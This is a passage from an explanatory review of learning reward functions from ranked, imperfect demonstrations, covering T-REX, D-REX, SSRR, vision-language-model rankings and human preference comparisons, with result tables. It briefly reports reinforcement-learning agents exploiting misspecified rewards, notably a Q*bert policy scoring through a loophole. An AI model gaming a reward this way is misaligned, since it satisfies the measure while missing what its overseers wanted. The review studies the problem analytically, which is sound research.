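| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
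| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The largest relative gains came from the worst demonstrations, as the condition would suggest. They were about fourfold in the first stage of both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and no more than twofold after that. HalfCheetah still travelled furthest in absolute terms when the demonstrations were better. In HalfCheetah's first stage, the demonstrator crawled, and the T-REX policy crawled similarly but faster. The learned reward favoured forward movement, but the robot did not discover the upright gait that the demonstrator learned later in training.

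Brown and colleagues also tested the learned rewards directly, by using them to score recordings much better than any in the training data. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, predicted returns tracked true returns well. The highest-scoring observation in Space Invaders showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the screen. These results are good evidence of extrapolation, because neither copying nor luck in reinforcement learning can explain them.

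Demonstrations from novice human players were a harder test. Brown and colleagues selected 12 human episodes per game from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset and again ranked them by their true scores. The T-REX scores are again the best of three runs.

| Game | Best novice episode | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
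| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

T-REX won in three of the five games. In Ms Pacman it also fell below the novices' average of 818.

### Why some runs failed, and some wins mean little

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, the player must find a way through a maze while balancing several objectives. In Hero, for example, the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. *SPLASH!* attributes the trouble with Hero and Montezuma's Revenge to the difficulty of learning a reward for a complex task and to comparing pieces from different subtasks.

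The learned reward for Hero captured some useful information, giving its lowest value to a scene in which the player's own bomb killed the player and left the wall standing. But an obvious disaster is much easier to recognise than a corridor that leads somewhere, so the reward may still have been a poor guide to progress. The search may also have failed, because a policy that never reaches the next room cannot collect a reward there, however accurate the reward function is. Brown and colleagues trained the robots on the true reward for comparison but report no such runs for the Atari games, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

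Pong counts among the seven successes, but a score of −2 is still a loss. The learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner, probably because all the demonstrations were defeats. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so a defeat by 21 to 15 lasts longer than one by 21 to 0, and within this set longer games were better. The ranking contained nothing to distinguish a one-sided win from a one-sided loss, which is just as short.

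In Ant, the learned reward correlated only weakly with the true one. The first stage still produced a small improvement, from 1.6 to 4.9, compared with 182 using the true reward. In the second stage, T-REX used 40 correctly ranked demonstrations, more than in any other test, but the resulting agent travelled only about an eighth as far as the best demonstration.

The Q*bert score of 32,346 is the most impressive result but the least informative. The policy learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy, Coily, into jumping off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward extrapolated poorly in Q*bert. Reinforcement learning apparently happened upon a behaviour that scored well on both the learned reward and the true one. The same mismatch between the two rewards could have produced a useless policy. Without Q*bert and Pong, five clear successes remain,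 in the same five games where the learned reward extrapolated well.

### What later work has achieved

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, averaged results over three training runs instead of reporting the best run. Their method uses machine-made rankings and also accounts for the likely difference in quality between two trajectories. It beat the best demonstration in five of six Atari games, though one of the five was Q*bert, where it exploited a known loophole. The exception was Pong, where it averaged 17.8, above the average demonstration's 15.3 but below the best one's 20. In Breakout it averaged 262 against the best demonstration's 230, but the standard deviation was 149, so this is weak evidence that it surpassed the demonstrator.

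Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for T-REX itself in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They ran it as a baseline on 100 demonstrations per task, again averaging over three runs. Their own method, MinSubFI, adjusts a policy without learning a reward function, aiming to do at least as well as the demonstrations on each of several hand-specified costs, such as a landing craft's tilt and its distance from the pad. They also tried a version of T-REX that learned only weights for those costs.

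| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with given costs | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 112 | 284 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker2d | 968 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

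Standard T-REX beat the average demonstration on three of the six tasks and the best demonstration only on cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. On human play it did far worse than the people it learned from. The comparison is somewhat unfair to T-REX, because Shah and colleagues were testing a rival method and did little tuning. Their sets also included some very good demonstrations, whereas Brown and colleagues had removed the better robot recordings. But real collections of human attempts are often mixed in quality like this. The version of MinSubFI in the table also struggled to beat the best demonstration, doing so on only two tasks.

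T-REX did much better in Hopper and lunar lander when it was given the right features, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in learning what to measure. It succeeded in cartpole, keeping the pole upright almost perfectly, but its policy moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrations did. Shah and colleagues point out that the demonstrator might find this unacceptable, although the official score doesn't account for it.

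Other researchers have tried to avoid the risks of new states by never letting the policy explore. *TROFI* (2025) labels every recording in a fixed dataset with its T-REX reward, then trains a policy on them with an algorithm that penalises actions unlike the recorded ones. The tests used simulated Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots and a 3D video game, with rankings taken from true scores. On Hopper data from a middling policy, TROFI scored 80.3 on a normalised scale, compared with 30.0 for behavioural cloning and 59.3 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Across all 13 datasets, the totals were 1,052 for TROFI, 616 for cloning and 1,026 for the true reward. The TROFI totals are slightly inflated because they use the number of ranked trajectories that worked best in preliminary experiments.

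*TROFI* explains that a learned reward can beat the true one because it makes future returns easier for the algorithm to estimate. When the researchers rescaled the true reward for HalfCheetah to resemble the learned one, performance on the true reward improved too. So part of the gain came from the reward's numerical form rather than from a better understanding of the goal. The penalty for straying from the data also contributes to performance. On the medium-quality Hopper data, the algorithm scored 49.0 with random rewards, well above cloning. In the 3D game, a constant reward scored 33.1, cloning 33.8 and TROFI 34.5, so that test provides very little evidence about the value of the ranking.

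*SPLASH!* (2025) tested a learned reward on a longer task but did not train a policy on that reward, so it does not show whether the resulting behaviour would surpass the demonstrator. It recorded 50 games of simulated capture-the-flag in which a person directed two boats with commands such as "attack" and "defend". It then added noise to a cloned policy to make ranked recordings, and kept the better play out of the training data. The learned reward predicted the true scores of the withheld games much more accurately than D-REX did. Real boats later won one game, lost one and drew one on the Charles River in Boston, but they were following the cloned policy.

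Some of the largest recent improvements have been in physical robots, and comparisons were one of several causes. *Robometer* (2026) learned from over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Nobody had to compare the videos by hand. The program paired successful attempts with failed ones and videos of different tasks with each other, and it made artificial failures by running part of a successful video backwards. When it learned only to predict progress, its rankings of failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes had a correlation of 0.31 with the correct order. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

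The researchers then used Robometer's reward to improve a general-purpose robot policy. Within 45 minutes of practice, the policy's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent using RoboReward, a competing reward model that scores progress from 1 to 5. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 per cent, while RoboReward left it at 20. Each result comes from 20 trials, and the differences are large enough to take seriously. However, they show improvement over a weak starting policy, not over the demonstrators, because Robometer's training data included many expert demonstrations.

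A robot can also surpass a poor demonstration without ranking. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that learned to insert a plug from one clumsy demonstration of 99 steps. The first saved policy to succeed in all 50 of its trials inserted the plug in 54 steps. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) corrects flawed recordings to fit a formal specification of the task and uses them to guide reinforcement learning. In simulated navigation, this method matched or outperformed rewards designed by experts, and the robots incurred lower obstacle penalties. It suits tasks whose requirements somebody can write down, but the coffee robot's owner may be unable to do that.

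In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the reward of an agent that starts out performing badly and improves as it goes, like the partly trained programs in the T-REX experiments. They consider agents whose average loss from not knowing the best policy shrinks towards zero, and agents that settle into a policy that is nearly optimal but still somewhat random. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

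## Can the ranking be produced without asking a person?

In most of the T-REX experiments, the ranking came from the true score, which the coffee robot's owner does not have. The owner could rank the trips by hand, but Brown and colleagues note that this can be tedious and error-prone. Hand ranking also rules out old recordings that nobody ranked and attempts too similar in quality to rank. Researchers have therefore tried to get the ranking from added noise, the passage of time, other AI models, and records of success and failure. But each automatic rule replaces the owner's judgement with an assumption about the owner's goal, and that assumption can be wrong.

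### Ranking by added noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) generates worse attempts by adding noise to a program that imitates the owner's driving. The more of the program's moves are replaced with random ones, the worse the deliveries should get, so D-REX can rank them by how much noise it added. The method has five steps.

1. **Clone the demonstrator.** Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the recordings. Brown and colleagues used one recording of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot and ten episodes for each Atari game.

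2. **Add noise.** At each step the program follows the clone with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random. For the robots, ε took 20 evenly spaced values from 0 to just below 1. For the games it took five, from 0.02 to 1.

3. **Record the results.** The program ran the clone five times at each noise level for the robots and 20 times for the games, which gave 100 trajectories per task.

4. **Rank by noise level.** A trajectory with less noise counts as better than one with more. For the robots, Brown and colleagues dropped pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because their order is less reliable.

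5. **Continue as in T-REX.** The ranking by noise takes the place of the ranking by true score.

The fit gives a low weight to features that become more common as noise increases, and a high weight to features that become rarer. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets little weight either way. If the coffee robot's owner avoids the rug better than chance, the robot will spend a larger share of its time there on noisier trips, and the learned reward will penalise the rug. In the submarine game Seaquest, the learned reward included a large penalty for an imminent collision with an enemy.

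The demonstrations again came from partly trained programs, and each D-REX score is the best of three training runs. The last column gives the control, a policy rewarded only for surviving.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
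| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the control also beat the best demonstration, so a policy could surpass the demonstrator there without any ranking. Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders are better evidence because the control fell short of the best demonstration in all three. HalfCheetah is also persuasive because the clone that generated the training data scored below zero. In Hopper, the D-REX policy was erratic, with a standard deviation of 1,574 over 20 trials, and GAIL had a higher average, 2,700.

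In Pong, the demonstrator won by 3.7 points on average and the clone by 8.6, but the D-REX policy lost by 9.5. Copying the demonstrator worked much better than trying to infer the goal. Pong was the only one of the seven games in which the D-REX policy's worst episode was worse than the demonstrator's worst.

### When more noise is not worse

D-REX assumes that the clone is better than a random policy and that more noise makes the clone worse. Brown and colleagues tested both assumptions on all nine tasks. The clone's average true score fell almost steadily as they added noise, until it matched that of a random policy.

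They also give a simplified argument for why this should happen. Suppose each state has one best action out of A possible actions, and the clone picks it with probability β. With noise level ε, the chance of a wrong action is

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(A − 1)/A.

For a coffee robot with four possible moves and β = 0.7, a trip of 20 moves contains on average 6 wrong moves without noise, 10.5 at ε = 0.5 and 15 at ε = 1. Noise raises this average only if the clone chooses the best move more often than chance would (β > 1/A), and reduces it if the clone does worse than chance.

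The argument treats β as the same in every state, but it isn't for a demonstrator with bad habits. Suppose again that a blocked camera makes the owner detour past the window on every trip. At the square where the owner always turns the wrong way, β is zero, and a random move is more likely to be right than the clone's. The noisy trips may still be worse overall, so the ranking can be correct. But they spend a smaller share of their time near the window, so the fitted reward will favour the window as if the owner wanted to go there. D-REX tends to reward habits like this one because noise disrupts them, though it can still correct occasional slips, which become more frequent with noise.

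A count of wrong actions also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A random move that does little harm in the middle of an empty floor could end the trip beside a staircase.

The experiments also turned up two practical exceptions. In most of the Atari games, a clone with no noise often got stuck, so a little noise was better than none. In Breakout, for example, it might lose the ball and never launch another. The lowest noise level for the games was therefore 0.02. The other exception was the tendency to wait at the start screen. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy, ranking inactivity last, puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing might be the best policy in very risky settings.

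### Does the amount of noise matter?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their sizes. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, which introduced the SSRR method, criticises this with a small theorem. If three recordings have low, intermediate and high noise, and the returns of the first and last are fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when the middle return is exactly halfway between them. This holds whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100 per cent or 0, 1 and 100 per cent, although a run with 1 per cent noise should be almost as good as one with none.

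The theorem is correct, but it assumes that each return can be fitted independently. In D-REX, a single reward function scores every recording, and a run with 1 per cent noise passes through nearly the same states as a run with none. Their returns therefore stay close together, even if moving them apart would lower the loss.

To find how noise actually affects performance, the SSRR researchers trained good policies for five Atari games and five simulated robots, added noise, and recorded the true scores. A four-parameter S-shaped curve fitted the results with an average R² (the share of variation the curve explains) of 0.996. The relationship they attribute to D-REX reached 0.812. However, these policies were trained to be optimal, and a policy cloned from a clumsy demonstrator may decline differently.

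SSRR has three phases. In the first, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learns a rough reward function and a policy from the demonstrations. AIRL works like GAIL, except that its second network also supplies a reward function. SSRR then adds noise to the policy and scores the resulting recordings with the rough reward. In the second phase, it fits an S-shaped curve to those scores, which smooths out some of the rough reward's errors. In the third, it trains a new reward network so that the total reward for each recording matches the height of the curve at that recording's noise level. Reinforcement learning with the new reward then produces the final policy.

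The researchers also changed how the data was made with a variant called Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise while AIRL is still training so that the rough reward function is exposed to bad behaviour early. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards when they varied the fitting method and the data source separately.

| Robot | D-REX fit, cloned policy | SSRR fit, cloned policy | D-REX fit, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR fit, Noisy-AIRL |
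|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

In Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from the data. Both ways of fitting failed on recordings from a cloned policy but worked well on recordings from Noisy-AIRL. In Ant, the improvement required changing both the data and the way of fitting, and the D-REX fit did worse on the Noisy-AIRL recordings than on those from the cloned policy.

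Policies trained on the SSRR rewards scored 2,853 in HalfCheetah, 3,298 in Hopper and 3,944 in Ant. The best demonstrations had scored 1,085, 1,253 and 1,202 respectively, and D-REX policies scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. For both methods, the researchers fitted five reward functions and used the one that correlated best with the true reward, which a user without the true reward could not do.

They also tested SSRR on a real robot arm playing table tennis. A person demonstrated five weak topspin strokes by guiding the arm by hand. The learned stroke succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for AIRL. In ten successful strokes, the ball came back 32 per cent faster than in the demonstrations, and its downward acceleration, which topspin increases, was 14 per cent higher. The test was small, but it shows that the approach can improve on a person's demonstrations outside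 a simulator.

### The direction matters more than the curve

In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested which stages of SSRR are necessary, using HalfCheetah and Hopper. Information about the noise level was essential, but the shape of the noise curve mattered less than SSRR's argument suggests. They first removed the curve and trained the new reward network to match AIRL's rough scores directly. The three resulting HalfCheetah policies scored between −334 and −248, while the demonstrations averaged 1,085. In Hopper, the scores were just over 1,000, slightly below the demonstrations' 1,130.

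They then replaced the S-shaped curve with other shapes. In one version they fitted each shape to AIRL's scores, as SSRR does. In another they drew a curve by hand, from 1 at no noise to about 0 at full noise. The table gives the average HalfCheetah score over three runs, with its standard error.

| Shape of the curve | Fitted to AIRL's scores | Drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 1,149 ± 945 | 3,376 ± 638 |
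| Straight line | 821 ± 209 | 4,947 ± 515 |
| Quadratic | 775 ± 419 | 2,521 ± 798 |
| Exponential | 476 ± 881 | 2,046 ± 1,229 |

The four hand-drawn curves are based only on the assumption that noisier behaviour is worse, with no measurement of how quickly performance declines, and all four had higher averages than any fitted curve. Cui and colleagues suggest that this assumption is the main reason both SSRR and D-REX can surpass the demonstrator. Outside the demonstrations, AIRL's reward can be too high or too low, and the noise ranking forces it to decrease as behaviour becomes more random.

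The evidence supports this only within narrow limits. With three runs per curve, the standard errors are too large to rank the shapes. The hand-drawn curves also changed the scale of the reward, which may account for part of their advantage. In both tasks the goal is to run faster, and a robot that moves its joints at random hardly moves forward, so less random behaviour also means faster running. Cui and colleagues note that extrapolation is easy in such tasks.

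Their individual runs also cast doubt on choosing a reward function by its correlation with the true reward on recorded behaviour. One HalfCheetah policy trained on a fitted S-shaped curve scored −699, although its reward had a correlation of 0.969. The best run with the same kind of curve scored 2,419 with a slightly lower correlation, 0.955. Some of this variation comes from reinforcement learning itself, but a high correlation does not guarantee a good policy.

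Cui and colleagues then simplified the idea with Aux-AIRL, which adds one term to AIRL's training to increase the gap in predicted reward between the policy and a noisier version of it. Aux-AIRL scored 2,192 in HalfCheetah and 1,454 in Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for plain AIRL. The gains are modest, but Aux-AIRL needs only one stage of training, compared with four for SSRR.

Li and colleagues still used the size of the difference between two recordings. They assumed that the difference in return is proportional to the distance between the two policies that produced the recordings, and used this to shape how the network represents trajectories. Their method reached correlations with the true reward as high as 0.99. The assumption has the same weakness as the noise ranking, since two policies can be far apart and equally good, such as two that take routes around opposite sides of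 the rug.

### Degrading the learner instead of its actions

Random actions are a crude way to make a policy worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) argue in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* that noise has little effect if it occurs while the robot is idle. They add that noise alone rarely produces the worst possible behaviour. If a robot that is supposed to run acts at random, it stays roughly where it is, but it would score lower by running backwards.

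Their method, S3RR, keeps SSRR's curve but trains several separate policies, each with a different handicap. They tried three kinds:

- fewer demonstrations, with ten for the best policy and one for the worst
- smaller neural networks, with between five layers and one
- a stronger penalty on the size of the policy network's weights, which pushes many of them to zero

With the weight penalty, the learned reward in HalfCheetah had a correlation of 0.996 with the true one, and the policy scored 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration and 2,853 for SSRR. The score was 4,968 with smaller networks. With fewer demonstrations, it was only 573, below the average demonstration.

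In Ant, all three versions failed. Their policies scored about 950, while the demonstrations averaged 1,298 and SSRR reached 3,944. With the weight penalty, the assumed ranking was wrong. Policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, but the one trained with a penalty of 10 acted randomly, so the program ranked a good policy below one that acted randomly. The version with fewer demonstrations failed despite a correlation of 0.941.

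Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading behaviour suits every task. The user therefore has to choose one for each task, which is hard without the true reward. Somebody could watch a few recordings to check that the degraded policies are worse, but that means asking a person for comparisons again.

### Ranking by time

A learner's later attempts are usually better than its earlier ones, so the date of each recording can also supply a ranking. Brown and colleagues tested this in the original T-REX paper, ranking the same recordings of simulated robots by when the training program produced them instead of by their true returns.

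The results were about as good as with the correct ranking. In HalfCheetah, the time-ordered versions travelled 51, 55 and 155 units across the three stages, compared with 47, 62 and 143 for the correct ranking. In Hopper, they travelled about 11 units in every stage, compared with 15, 10 and 16. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight tests with either ranking. The exception was again the second stage of Ant, where the time-ordered version travelled 1.3 units, compared with 7.3 for the correct ranking.

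This was a favourable test because the learner was a reinforcement learning program that improved by training on the true reward, which is what T-REX was meant to recover. An owner practising with the coffee robot would improve less steadily. They might get tired, try a new route, or decide after a week that avoiding the rug matters more than speed.

A ranking by time treats a fixed habit differently from a ranking by noise. If the owner detours past the window on every trip, the detour is equally common in early and late recordings, so the ranking gives no evidence for rewarding or penalising the window. A habit that grows with practice is more dangerous. If the owner becomes confident enough to cut across the corner of the rug, the later trips will contain more rug squares, and the learned reward will favour them.

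Anything else that changes over the same period can also distort the learned reward. If the owner practises from the afternoon into the evening, the later camera images will be darker, and a neural network could learn to reward darkness. The T-REX experiments could not reveal this problem because they used simulated robots, and the lighting in the simulation did not change with the time of day.

### Asking a vision-language model

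Rankings based on noise or time come from the demonstrator's behaviour. Another option is to describe the goal in words and have an AI model, such as a vision-language model, do the comparing. A vision-language model is a neural network that can answer questions about pictures after training on very large collections of images and text.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used such models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, to compare images. The user writes a short description of the goal, such as opening a drawer, and provides no demonstrations. While the robot practises, the program stores camera images and gives the model random pairs to compare. The model first describes and compares the two images in free text. It then receives its own description and chooses the image that shows the goal closer to completion, or neither. The program discards the pairs with no clear winner and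 fits a reward function to the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy and improving the reward function.

The model could instead give each image a score, but Wang and colleagues argue that such scores are noisy and inconsistent. They found that comparisons outperformed both scoring from 0 to 1 and older models that measure how closely an image matches a piece of text. The seven simulated tasks included balancing a pole, pushing a ball into a goal, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling it. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also describes the image-matching scores as noisy, and trains a policy directly on the model's preferences, without a reward function.

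For the coffee robot, this approach has an advantage over D-REX because the model isn't given the owner's driving, so it cannot treat the detour past the window as part of the goal. But it relies on the written description and a general idea of the task. If the owner writes only "bring the coffee to my desk", the model is likely to rank an image higher when the robot is nearer the desk, even if the robot is on the rug, so the owner would have to think to mention the rug.

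Another limitation is that a single image does not show what the robot did earlier. A picture of the robot halfway to the desk, for example, does not show whether it crossed the rug on the way. Wang and colleagues say their method is meant for tasks where an image, or a sequence of images, shows how well the task is going.

Models can also rank several images at once. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images per query. They fitted the reward with the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry that treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the images, then the best of those left, and so on. The table shows the trained policies' success rates on three simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. For the two methods that use lists, it gives the best result across the three list lengths.

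| Method | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 54% | 41% |
| Lists split into pairs, Bradley–Terry | 89% | 52% | 45% |
| Single pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F, two queries per pair | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

On the button task, Plackett–Luce with lists of four images succeeded 41 per cent of the time (standard error 18 percentage points), compared with 28 per cent (12) for RL-VLM-F and 38 per cent (16) for single pairs. This is weak evidence for longer lists, because the standard errors are large and lists of three and five images gave only 22 and 26 per cent. Splitting the same kind of ranking into pairs did slightly better than Plackett–Luce, at 45 per cent, but Katkuri and colleagues found no significant difference between the two ways of using a list after correcting for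 multiple tests. On the drawer task, the pairwise methods had the highest averages.

The gap to the oracle baseline, a reference point for ideal feedback, is more informative. It is large for the door and button tasks, so the model's rankings, or the small number of them, missed much of what the robot needed to learn. Katkuri and colleagues made only four queries in each round of training. When they cut this to one for the drawer task, with lists of three, average success fell from 74 to 49 per cent, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 85 per cent.

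Their "automatic" setup also took human effort. They chose a camera position for each task, made the robot transparent so it would not block the view, and needed several trials to find tasks that worked. The models they tried struggled with complex scenes, especially those involving grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in a preliminary task.

These experiments measure success by the simulator's own criterion, so they test only indirectly whether the model's answers match a person's. Almost everyone agrees on whether a drawer is closed, but matching a person's answers would be harder for goals on which people differ, such as how close a robot may pass to somebody carrying a hot drink.

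### Using recorded successes and failures

Collections of robot recordings often include whether each attempt succeeded, and a program can turn these labels into comparisons by ranking successful attempts above failed ones. *Robometer* was trained on such comparisons to make use of failed attempts, which are abundant. Judging what percentage of a task a failed attempt completed is much harder than judging that a successful attempt was better. The trained model also predicts whether the robot has succeeded at each moment, so it can detect failures and filter training data as well as supply rewards.

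Another way to use failures is to describe them in detail. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) trains a reward model on annotated recordings of many kinds of robot failure. The model receives the task instruction and up to eight images from the attempt so far. People spot-check the draft annotations, and an automatic check sends questionable ones to a person for correction. Much of the human work goes into checking labels, which may be quicker than writing them but still depends on a person's judgement of what counts as a failure.

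Ranking attempts by success labels assumes that the person who recorded the labels and the person who will use the robot want the same result. The labels also don't distinguish between successful attempts. If the label records only whether the coffee arrived, deliveries across the rug and around it both count as successes, and comparing successes with failures does not teach the robot which route its owner wants.

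## What changes when people compare behaviour during training?

With T-REX, the coffee robot's owner does nothing more after ranking the trips, so nobody looks at the new routes the robot tries while it learns. Christiano and colleagues had people keep comparing behaviour throughout training, so the reward function could change in response to behaviour that didn't exist at the start. This requires somebody to stay available while the program trains and to answer far more questions than it takes to rank 12 episodes.

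### The training loop

The loop needs no demonstrations. It starts from a policy that acts at random, and three processes then run side by side:

1. **The policy acts.** A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. **A person compares.** The program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the latest behaviour, favouring pairs on which several reward networks disagree. The person picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
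3. **The program refits the reward model.** It minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the answers collected so far, and the policy then trains on the updated reward.

The clips people compare come from the policy's recent behaviour, so the comparisons change as the policy improves. Early pairs might show two ways of falling over, and later pairs two ways of walking.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so the 700 comparisons for a robot task took under an hour and the 5,500 for an Atari game took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour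 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The judges saw less than 1 per cent of the program's behaviour.

Comparisons were most frequent at the start of training. A quarter of the robot comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and the rate of comparisons then fell in proportion to 2,000,000 / (2,000,000 + T) after T steps, which halves it by step two million. This schedule gives the policy a usable reward early and saves some comparisons for behaviour that appears later. For Atari, the program fitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips of bad play would not outweigh the new ones.

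### How human answers compared with simulated ones

On the eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match policies trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On most Atari games, 5,500 human answers did about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers sometimes did worse because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and an uneven pace of work bunched the answers around a few moments in training.

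In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Human answers worked better than the simulated comparer's in Ant and Enduro. In Ant, the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. In Enduro, a policy that explores at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it learns little from the true score, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

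Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers did the judging on two of the robot tasks. It seems safe to conclude that human answers are somewhat less useful than simulated ones, but a second run could easily change the figures for individual tasks.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no score existed. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, and HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught a car to stay level with the traffic. The method is meant for such tasks, but the researchers made all the comparisons themselves and could judge success only by watching.

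### Adding demonstrations to the loop

A policy that starts at random limits what a person can teach it. If the coffee robot never leaves the kitchen, the owner can compare only clips of the kitchen, and those comparisons contain no information about the rug in the next room. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by starting the policy from demonstrations.

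Their program first clones an expert's play. A judge compares clips of the cloned policy's play, and the program fits a first reward model to those comparisons. In each of the next 500 rounds, the policy practises for 100,000 steps, the judge compares randomly chosen pairs of new clips, and the program refits the reward model. The demonstrations stay in the training data throughout, and an extra term in the policy's loss keeps the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of other actions. In some experiments, the program also makes comparisons without the judge by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the cloned policy and marking the expert's as better.

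Ibarz and colleagues tested nine Atari games with schedules of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. A simulated comparer made most of the comparisons, but contractors made them for one version of the method, on the two largest schedules. The contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, or every 12 cycles. At that rate, a full run takes about 42 sessions over ten days.

Demonstrations made the biggest difference where exploration is hard. Without them, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, the smallest schedule of comparisons with demonstrations beat the largest without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough to help a good deal. Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

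Ibarz and colleagues estimated that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They had to estimate this time because most of the answers to the comparisons were simulated. They assumed people make 750 comparisons an hour and added the time spent playing the demonstrations. At that rate, the full schedule of comparisons takes about nine hours, while the demonstrations for one game take between 12 and 84 minutes. The estimate leaves out the time the demonstrator, an expert game tester, had spent getting good at the games.

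The table shows average scores on the full schedule, with simulated answers and the free comparisons included. The last column shows scores for the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
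| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

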